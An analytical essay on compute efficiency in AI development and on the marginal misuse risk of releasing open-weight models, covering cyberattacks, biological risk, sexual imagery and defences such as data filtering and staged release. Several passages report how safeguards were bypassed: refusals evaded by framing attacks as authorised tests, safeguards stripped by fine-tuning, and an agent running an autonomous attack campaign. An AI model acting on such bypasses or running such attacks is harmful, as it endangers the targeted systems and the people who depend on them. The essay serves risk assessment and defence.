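The largest student scored between 87% and 97% as high as its teacher, R1. It does nearly as much arithmetic per token as R1 but needs only about a twentieth of the memory, because R1 has 671 billion parameters in total. The smallest student scored respectably on MATH but less than half as high as R1 on the other two tests.

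About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough for this kind of training. For the 32-billion-parameter student, this takes 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹), or 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and renting the hardware would cost between $900 and $4,300. R1 itself took about 5,000 times as much computation. The rental cost covers only the last step, because Alibaba had already pretrained the student and DeepSeek had already pretrained the teacher.

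Ho estimates from these student models that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed several-fold for a given GPQA score and a hundredfold or more for a given MATH score. The discrepancy makes him wary, so he looks for broader comparisons. Olmo 3, an open-source model, beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth of the tokens, though distillation was only one part of its recipe. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is plausibly several times smaller than GPT-5, yet voters who compared their answers preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. From this limited evidence, he infers that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of skills, which is enough to narrow a tenfold gap in compute but probably not to close it.

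His reasons for thinking the saving stops there are fairly convincing. A small student model cannot store all the knowledge in a large teacher model, and it does worst on questions that depend on recalling facts. The leading laboratories can keep their best models to themselves or sell them only to selected customers. A model that reasons well across many kinds of task generally needs reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own successes and failures, so its developer still has to build the practice tasks and pay to run the attempts.

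Distillation helps developers who are behind more than those in the lead. A frontier laboratory can distil its own large models into cheaper ones, as OpenAI does, but it has no stronger outside model to distil.

### The dispute over Chinese models

By April 2026, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens that way, 25 times the number needed to distil R1. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict it when the aim is to build a competitor.

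An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, 2026), but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

Both sides could be roughly right. If distillation makes a laboratory's compute go three to five times as far, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute would still be short by a factor of two to three. Distillation would be the largest single factor in narrowing the gap, but the laboratory would have to make up the rest in other ways. DeepSeek, for example, has also invented a form of attention that needs less memory, among other techniques. Outsiders do not know how much of the Chinese companies' training data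 came from American models, so public evidence cannot settle the matter. If American companies successfully block the practice, the lag should lengthen noticeably under the official's view and only a little if that view is wrong.

### Pooling chips over the internet

Pooling does nothing to reduce the compute a model needs. It divides the bill among many people, and usually makes the total somewhat larger.

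Training a model on computers in different places is slow because they have to communicate over the internet. In ordinary training, each machine holds a copy of the model, works through its share of a batch, and exchanges adjustments with the others before the next batch. These exchanges are quick inside a data centre. Epoch AI calculates that over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second, each exchange for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size would take eight days, and the whole training run would take 5,000 years. Participants therefore let their copies train separately for a while, then exchange compressed summaries of what changed.

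The largest completed run of this kind is Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion training tokens that its developers announced in March 2026. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join, and the organisers did not vet participants. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a round of training roughly as follows:

1. Each participant trains its copy for 30 steps, which takes about 20 minutes, on data that the system has assigned to it.
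2. The participant's software works out how much each weight has changed and divides the changes into blocks of 4,096. It keeps the 64 largest in each block, rounds them to 2 bits, and saves what it left out for later rounds.
3. A validator tests some of the submissions on small samples of text. It marks a participant down if the update helps more with random text than with the assigned text, which suggests that the participant copied someone else's work.
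4. Everyone downloads the best submissions, at most 20, and applies their average.

Compression keeps 64 of the 4,096 values in each block. Each kept value takes 14 bits, 2 for the value and 12 for its position, while each original value took 32, so the block shrinks by a factor of 146. Communication then takes about 70 seconds per round, and the chips are computing 94.5% of the time. An average of 16.9 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part at some point. Training took an estimated 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, calculated as 6 × 72 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens.

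The researchers compared the result with two models of similar size from ordinary data centres:

| | Covenant-72B | Llama 2 70B | K2 65B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| Approximate FLOP | 4.8 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.1% | 65.6% | 65.5% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8% | 57.4% | 53.8% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 80.6% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
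| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9% | 80.4% | 76.4% |

Training Covenant-72B was a real achievement for strangers on ordinary internet connections, but it was less impressive as a way to save compute. The run used more than half as much compute as Llama 2, which came out in July 2023. Even if the compute needed to match a given model fell only threefold a year, a developer in March 2026 should have been able to match Llama 2 with about an eighteenth of its compute. The team's plain dense design and almost exclusive use of ordinary web text probably explain more of this gap than the network does. But pooling computers also makes training less efficient. In experiments with this style of training, going from one participant to eight reduced performance as much as cutting compute by a third, and Epoch AI extrapolates that a run with 10,000 participants would need six times the compute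 of a centralised one.

Covenant-72B was trained on about 160 chips, whereas a frontier model uses tens or hundreds of thousands, Clark notes in *ImportAI 449*. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled runs used about a thousandth of the training compute of the largest models. Compute had been growing 20-fold a year for pooled runs since 2020 and 5-fold for frontier runs, so pooled runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch does not expect them to catch up this decade, because they would need an enormous number of chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation.

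Growth seems to have stalled since March 2026, at least in the size of the largest run. Three later projects are worth comparing with Covenant-72B:

- **Orion-100B** has more parameters, but its developers stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. That makes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, one seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, presents it as a test of a different method, in which each participant holds only a slice of the model and needs a single chip at $1.25 an hour. He puts the price of joining Covenant-72B at about $50 an hour, too much for nearly everyone.
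- **Pluralis-8B** used the slicing method for a complete run. *Agora*, the July paper on it, reports 8.6 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens and 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. *Agora* (2026) puts its efficiency at 63% of a data centre's. The total was about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, an eighteenth of Covenant-72B, and no participant ever held all the weights.
- **Teutonic-I**, from August, also has 8.6 billion parameters. It came out of a contest in which participants took turns improving the current best version. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports an average of 62.3% on 11 benchmarks, against 57.6% for Covenant-72B, but nobody has independently reproduced the scores, and the developers have not said whether they checked the training data for test questions.

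Teutonic runs on the network that trained Covenant-72B. In April, after the Covenant team left, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans to train a trillion-parameter model there, and there is no sign that anyone has completed it. Marin's run, on donated chips held by one organisation, uses more than five times as much compute as Covenant-72B did. For now, a small team that wants to train a large model does better to get chips from one generous owner than from several dozen strangers.

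Large companies have less reason to adopt pooling than the other three methods, since they can afford to build efficient data centres. Pooling could make training harder to regulate long before it produces frontier models, because authorities can watch a few huge sites much more easily than hundreds of scattered machines.

### Whether compute still decides who leads

An efficiency gain rarely benefits only the developer who needed it most. When DeepSeek publishes a better form of attention, OpenAI can use it on far more chips. The leaders can also run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research. Ho calls this advantage noticeable but not yet decisive, and expects it to grow. The available measurements suggest that followers are about keeping pace, with open models a fairly steady few months behind, though Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese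 AI may be "actually widening".

Some of that steadiness may come from how people measure. Suppose a small developer's model answers 90% of a test correctly and a frontier model 99%. A year later, the scores are 99% and 99.9%. The gap has shrunk from 9 points to 0.9, yet the small developer's model still makes ten times as many mistakes. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. On any measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score, the gap between two developers eventually shrinks to nothing, even if one of them increases its compute exponentially faster than the other. On many measures without a limit, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap persists or grows. Among measures that grow smoothly enough, the gap closes on those that rise more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and persists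 or grows on the rest.

The right measure depends on the use. AISI's simulated network attack has 32 steps. If each step must succeed on the first try, a model that gets each one right 99% of the time completes the attack in 72% of attempts, while a model that gets each one right 90% of the time completes it in 3%. A small gap on a test of single steps can therefore lead to a large gap on the whole attack. The gap matters less when the target is a hospital with old, unpatched equipment, because once a model trained with little computing power is good enough to break in, a better one adds little for the attacker. If the hospital's defenders use frontier models to repair the network, breaking in becomes harder and the gap matters again.

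"Frontier capability on small compute" is therefore a fair description of matching what the best models could do about a year ago, or of matching today's best models on a narrow skill. Even then, the small compute figure a developer announces often leaves out the teacher model, the existing base model and the experiments, which took a great deal of compute, whether the developer's or someone else's. The phrase does not describe a laboratory that leads across the board with a tenth of its rivals' compute. That would take an advance as large as reasoning models, and one that rivals could not quickly copy. Publishing the weights makes copying easier.

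## What an open release adds to the risk of misuse

A criminal can download published weights as easily as a rival laboratory can. But some of what he does with them he could have done anyway, using a closed model, an older open one, a search engine or a textbook. The harm that people do with a model is therefore usually greater than the harm its release causes. Researchers call the second quantity the marginal risk of the release:

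marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Both terms cover the same period, and the second assumes that closed models, earlier open models and ordinary tools are still available. Expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and by the damage from a success.

Suppose criminals in one country attack 200 hospital networks a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $20 million of damage per success. Expected harm is $200 million a year. After an open-weight model is released, they make 240 attempts a year and succeed in 6%, so expected harm rises to $288 million. The marginal risk is the increase of $88 million a year, even if every criminal now uses the model. If hospitals also use the model and fix enough weak points to cut the success rate of those 240 attempts to 4%, expected harm is $192 million and the marginal risk is minus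 $8 million.

This way of counting entered the debate on open models through Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), who adapted it from threat modelling in computer security. Their framework has six steps:

1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
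3. Establish what already protects people against it, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add to the existing risk, given those defences.
5. Work out how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Taken alone, those six had not shown that open models increased the risks, though this did not mean the risks were small.

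Step 4 depends on the choice of baseline. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, warns that comparisons can mislead when researchers use different baselines. Closed models are the most disputed part of the baseline. An open model adds little risk if a criminal can already trick an equally capable closed model into helping him, but it may add a great deal if the closed model's safeguards hold.

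### What GLM-5.3 did to Firefox

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws. They knew of no criminal who had successfully used an open model for this, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Tests in 2026 suggest that this judgement is out of date.

Mozilla publishes the source code of its Firefox browser, including security fixes that have not yet reached users. A skilled reader can work out the flaw from the fix and attack people who don't yet have the update. Few people used to have the expertise to do this. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could do it alone. For each Firefox version, they gave the model up to 48 hours and only the information that was public on the day of release.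 To succeed, it had to build a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

The $1,000 is the cost of one more attack once everything is in place. Epoch AI, where the researchers work, spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox experiments, including building a realistic offline environment. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so later attacks of this kind should be harder. Attempts against Google's Chrome, which cost about another $100,000, failed. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

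A closed model had already done something similar. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox repairs, but it had released the model only to selected defenders, so an ordinary criminal could hardly have used it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests but never got past Claude's. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so the comparison calls for some caution. Epoch's experience is consistent with their finding, though. Its researchers described the work as a security exercise, and no company that ran GLM-5.3 for them, including Z.ai, refused or intervened. All of those companies could have monitored the traffic, so offering a model as an online service protects people only if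 someone checks how it is used.

GLM-5.3 still cannot reliably complete a cyberattack from start to finish. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

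### Attacks on real systems

Laboratory results show what criminals could do, and two campaigns that researchers uncovered in the summer of 2026 give some idea of what has happened in practice.

Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the first of them because the attacker's AI agent accidentally exposed its own files to the internet. The attacker had connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, free software that lets a model carry out tasks by itself. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* recounts that he sent a single instruction over Telegram, and the agent then chose which software to attack. IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) reports that the agent went after about 460 targets and obtained login cookies from three compromised systems. Fewer than 1% of the attempts succeeded,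 but a low success rate matters less when each attempt costs almost nothing.

The open model probably gave the attacker some extra help. An AI-written summary in the OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) says that Western services refused the offensive tasks. But the attacker also used Western models for parts of the operation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*. DeepSeek also sells online access to its models. If the attacker used that service, the fault would lie more with the company's monitoring than with the published weights.

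The second campaign hit Taiwan's government in July. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) reports that the attackers' agents broke into 85 employee accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records in roughly four days. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack. The Israeli firm Dream, which investigated it, found that the attackers got past the models' refusals by calling the work an authorised test. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* describes the models as open-source. SecurityBrief Asia quotes Dream as calling them "public AI models", which could include closed ones.

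Neither case therefore clearly shows harm that required downloadable weights. In Taiwan, the agents exploited familiar weaknesses such as predictable passwords, and Dream stressed how much skilled work had gone into setting up the agents. People that skilled could probably have broken in without AI, but more slowly and into fewer systems. Earlier in the year, Lawfare had judged that open-weight models were speeding up expert attackers but could not run whole campaigns on request. The claim about speed still fits the evidence, but the claim about whole campaigns looks weaker after an agent pursued hundreds of targets on one instruction.

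Criminals misuse closed models too. Anthropic reported in late 2025 that it had stopped a largely automated espionage campaign that used its model. The developer of an open model can't stop an attacker who is running their own copy.

### Biological weapons

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested the biological risk of both the version it meant to release and what a determined attacker might turn it into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who still could not train such a model from scratch. The researchers rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it hardly ever refused, and trained it further on biology with a web browser. They then compared it with OpenAI's closed o3 and three open models: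 DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

OpenAI used the comparison with o3 to judge how dangerous the altered gpt-oss was in absolute terms. The company rates a model's biological capability High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and it had placed o3 below that level. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded the altered model did not reach High either.

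The other comparison assessed marginal risk by comparing gpt-oss with existing open models. On most tests, at least one of these models already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without a browser. The altered version was generally the strongest of the open models. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities".

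They probably overestimated the added risk, because they gave the rival models no harmful training, so an attacker could have got more out of those models than the scores suggest. However, they used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker could get from a closed model by tricking it. This assumption is generous to the attacker, and it makes any open model seem to add less to what closed models already offer.

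All these tests measured written answers. Producing a weapon also takes materials and laboratory skill, and even the altered model did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. They add that information may not be the main obstacle.

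The gpt-oss comparison supported one decision in 2025, but it is no reason to call a 2026 release safe. The results are 16 months old, and models have improved a great deal since. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product released shortly before gpt-oss, as High in biology. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, had cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6. If open models trail closed ones by roughly as long in biology, the best of them passed o3 some time ago.

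### Sexual images

People use open image models to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent and sexual images of children. This is the best-documented harm from open models, and it does not require frontier capability.

The first of these abuses is older than the models. People had long used Photoshop for it, and by 2020 a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Kapoor and colleagues nevertheless found that open models added considerable risk. A user can fine-tune one to depict a particular person and share the result, which people with no special skill can then use. Many of these models run on an iPhone or a MacBook, where no company sees the requests. A closed service can block such requests, but users can easily get around a block in an open model. Kapoor and colleagues point to several incidents that clearly harmed victims. They also cite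 a warning that AI-generated images of child abuse could overwhelm the police.

Recalling the general-purpose models would be impossible, so the recommended response is to act against the images and the models specially adapted to produce them. Even if future models had better safeguards, people could still use the models already on their computers.

### When small steps add up

Someone who already has four open image models gains little from a fifth, but the harm done with all five may still be large. The same problem affects every comparison between a new release and existing ones. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI judged gpt-oss against "a moving target". If each developer shows only that its model is slightly more dangerous than the last, every model can pass while the danger keeps growing.

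The following invented figures continue the hospital example. Different developers publish five models, A to E, at three-month intervals.

| Latest release | Expected harm per year | Added by this release | Added since before A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | – | – |
| A | $210 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| B | $221 million | $11 million | $21 million |
| C | $233 million | $12 million | $33 million |
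| D | $246 million | $13 million | $46 million |
| E | $260 million | $14 million | $60 million |

If a government allows any release that adds less than $15 million a year in expected harm, it will allow all five. Expected harm will then rise by 30%, even though every developer has followed the rule and reported its figures honestly.

Supporters of open release answer that blocking one model changes little when equally capable ones are public or soon will be. Suppose the government blocks only C. When D comes out three months later, it gives criminals everything C would have, so the block prevents a quarter of $12 million, or $3 million. If another company publishes a model as capable as C after one month, the block prevents only $1 million. Something similar happened with gpt-oss. Özcan and colleagues themselves note that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar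 capability without comparable evaluations. *Beyond the Binary* (2025), by the same three authors, had warned that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to open.

The objection and the answer are both sound because they apply to different decisions. C's developer controls one release, and withholding it prevents $1 million to $3 million of harm. If a government could hold back all five releases and their equivalents, its decision would affect about $60 million of harm a year. It is therefore weak reasoning to oppose regulating the whole series because one release adds little harm, or to blame one developer for all the harm because the total is large.

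The step-by-step rule also treats the same model differently depending on what was released before it. If C never comes out, D adds $25 million to the level that B left, so the rule blocks D too, although it would have allowed D after C. A company could get a very capable model past the rule by releasing it in stages.

A limit measured from a fixed starting point avoids this. If the five releases together may add at most $30 million a year, A and B pass and C fails. But if a foreign developer publishes C anyway, the total exceeds the limit, and the government has to block every later model, even one that adds almost nothing. Such a limit is fair and effective only if it binds nearly everyone who can train models of that quality.

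OpenAI's test of gpt-oss included a limit of this kind, since its definition of High does not change when other companies publish. The "moving target" complaint applies to the comparison with open rivals but not to this definition. Özcan and colleagues have a stronger case when they complain that OpenAI set its own standard and made the final decision without outside oversight.

Actual gains in capability from one model to the next can be large. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code. The two models came out about two months apart. If Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3's weights in August, criminals would probably have waited about ten weeks for something comparable, until Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. All six Firefox versions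 in Epoch's study came out during those ten weeks.

### Counting the benefits

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no way of weighing benefits against risks. A fair comparison has to measure benefits the same way as risks, by subtracting the good that people would have done without the release from the good they do with it.

Z.ai used its GLM models to look for flaws in 269 software projects and reported finding 2,436, some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). But closed models also find flaws. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, after getting access to Claude Mythos Preview. An open model may add little for an organisation with such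 access.

An open release offers more to people whom closed services turn away, people who must keep their data on site, and researchers who study a model's internal workings. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, leading American models declined to help and the company used GLM-5.2 instead. Researchers can repeat an experiment on an open model years later because nobody can withdraw their copy, whereas a closed model may become unavailable when its developer retires it.

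The wider benefits are harder to measure. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) counts more than 160,000 published variants of Alibaba's Qwen and 140,000 of Meta's Llama, but not how many of them are useful. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run, but they found little direct evidence on open-weight AI.

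The AI Frontiers article nevertheless makes a strong case for openness. It argues that if only a few companies control the best models, everyone else depends on their prices, rules and judgement, so anyone who wants to restrict publication should first produce good evidence of harm. In August 2025 the article also said that even the best models offered criminals "only negligible advantages". The Firefox study now makes that claim hard to defend for cyberattacks. Demanding evidence first is reasonable in most fields, but less so for open weights, because if the evidence arrives after publication, the model can no longer be withdrawn.

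In the hospital example, a release that raises the number of attempts from 200 to 240 does no net harm if hospitals can reduce the attackers' success rate to below about 4.2%. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, and Ament and colleagues think even that may be too slow. Hospitals update their software more slowly, so they may face the additional attacks well before they benefit much from the release.

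## What a developer can control before and after release

If attackers used an open-weight model against those hospitals, its developer could not monitor the attackers' traffic, close their accounts, or change or withdraw the model, because it gave up those controls when it published the weights. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged, when it announced GLM-5.3, that it could not control how people would change or use the model. Even NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter that argues against prohibiting open weights, concedes that altered copies are hard to trace.

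After release, the developer can still close its own download page and publish a corrected version. As the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* pointed out in 2025, closing the page slows the spread of a faulty model, and a good replacement makes it obsolete sooner. But even honest users may never hear of the correction.

Safeguards don't reliably stay in place after a model is published. Some are separate programs, such as a filter that screens requests, and whoever runs the model can leave them out. Others are trained into the weights, such as refusals, but people can remove these too. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards. Tse and colleagues add that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it. A request filter is still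 worth publishing with the weights, because it prevents accidents and stops people who lack the skill to remove it. But nearly everything a developer can do against a determined misuser has to happen before release.

### Filtering the training data

A model that has never read about a dangerous subject should be harder to misuse than one that has learned it and then been trained to keep quiet. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea on biology. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with the same design but differently filtered data. Their full filter had two stages:

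1. A program searched every document for 6,178 technical terms drawn from papers on risky biology. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed at once.
2. A small language model read the remaining documents and judged which ones contained the unwanted material.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed everything the keyword search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. This was crude because, in a check on labelled documents, more than half of what the keyword search flagged was harmless, though it caught 98% of the unwanted documents.

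The researchers then tested the models on biology that relates to weapons but is harmless in itself. They used four-option multiple-choice questions, both in the normal way and with the options hidden so that the model could not compare them. Guessing would score 25%.

| | No filter | Keywords only | Keywords only, then both stages for the last 50 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
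| Risky biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Filtering lowered the scores to about chance when the answer options were hidden, and roughly halfway to chance when the model could see them. It did not noticeably reduce general ability.

The researchers then imitated a misuser by training the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. Each step of this training adjusts the weights once. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as models with the best safeguards added afterwards. Training on harmless encyclopaedia articles quickly undid the added safeguards but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

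Ten thousand steps is not much. The attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost $50 to $100 at the rental rates Denain and Wu assume, and someone who can pay for that can pay for more. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would have more trouble finding good training material. The collection they used, with its companion tests, had cost its makers more than $200,000, and it was a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. Acquiring the material is a real obstacle for a lone amateur, but probably not for a government.

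Filtering also does little when the misuser supplies the missing information. On 1,000 further questions, the filtered models did well if the prompt included a summary of the paper that contained the answer. A model with web search could find such papers itself. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person could do the same search without the model. But experts search better than novices, and Casper and colleagues suspect that a model trained in the subject would also search better than one that wasn't, though they knew of no test of this on large models.

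Other experiments give mixed support:

- Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by a third relative to chance, and useful abilities survived.
- *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) covers models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at viral proteins only, and larger models tended to lose more. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that large models will work out what a filter removes, although the largest had only 3 billion parameters.
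- OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss was ineffective, according to Casper and colleagues. They suspect that the details of a filter matter a great deal, and developers seldom publish them.

Hacking is a harder case than biology because attackers need much of the same knowledge as good programmers. According to Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its improvements, including its leap in attack skills, came from later training, which a filter on the pretraining data would not have affected. Z.ai describes the skill as "emergent" and says that it developed faster than expected, but Axios reported that the company had deliberately let the model practise finding vulnerabilities. Z.ai could have left that practice out, though the model would then have been less useful to the defenders it hoped to serve. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the skill would have come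 from ordinary coding practice anyway.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

After training a model, developers can try to make its safeguards more durable. One of the better methods, circuit breaking, trains the model so that dangerous text produces scrambled internal signals while harmless text is processed as before. The inventors of such methods often report that they withstand hostile training on thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attack these methods, the best last for several hundred training steps, and the longer-lasting ones tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

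O'Brien and colleagues found that combining circuit breaking with filtering stopped models from using dangerous information in the prompt, which filtering alone had not done. The combination failed when the attacker also trained the model further. They also tried teaching a model false biology, but this brought no clear gain over filtering, and on some tests the model did better on risky biology than before.

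*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) describes one of two newer methods that act during pretraining. The method alternates normal training on filtered text with steps that make the model worse at predicting medical text. To restore the lost knowledge in a model of 1 billion parameters, a misuser would need over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. But most users want a model to know medicine, so a developer would need to target a much narrower subject, and it is unclear how well the method would work on one.

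*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a way to confine dangerous knowledge to separate modules of a model. A developer could delete these modules from the version it publishes and keep them in one it runs on its own servers for vetted customers. Some Anthropic researchers took part in the work, but the company has not tried the method at frontier scale or in its Claude models. It warns that some skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

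This work aims to make misuse harder. Casper and colleagues say that enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer should not treat a durable safeguard as permanent.

### Testing the model a misuser would have

A model can pass an ordinary safety test just by refusing to answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore calls for testing open-weight models after malicious fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the larger a model is, the more its dangerous abilities increase when its safeguards are removed.

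Anyone running such a test has to decide which misuser to imitate. Zhang proposes describing the misuser's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time before testing starts. Otherwise a company may report that its model is safe without saying from whom. The imagined misuser should be fairly capable even if most downloaders are amateurs because, as Tse and colleagues observe, one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for people who couldn't have removed them themselves.

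Few developers have reported testing of this kind. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most downloaded language model that each of ten organisations released in 2025. Six organisations mentioned removing unsafe data, but only OpenAI reported testing a maliciously altered model. None mentioned staged release, training against tampering or ways of tracing copies. A company may take precautions it does not document, but buyers and regulators have no way to know.

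The American company Thinking Machines went further with its Inkling models in 2026. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal tests, early access for four outside organisations, and versions of the models trained to comply with harmful requests. The company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. This was a serious effort, but the paper gives no scores. The only added training it mentions was for compliance, whereas OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss further in biology, which is closer to what someone determined to misuse a model would do.

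Outside testers need the weights to do the same, because asking a model questions can only show the minimum it is capable of. The UK AI Security Institute considers full-access audits and filtering the two most important precautions for open models. Governments can also do this testing. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the weights became public, and found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks.

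Passing a test, even a good one, is weak evidence of safety. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can postpone releasing a model's weights, which is irreversible, and learn from more limited access first. Thinking Machines describes stages that begin with access for a few vetted users, followed by a monitored public service, then fine-tuning on the company's own machines, and perhaps finally release of the weights. Until the weights are released, the developer keeps its controls and defenders have time to prepare.

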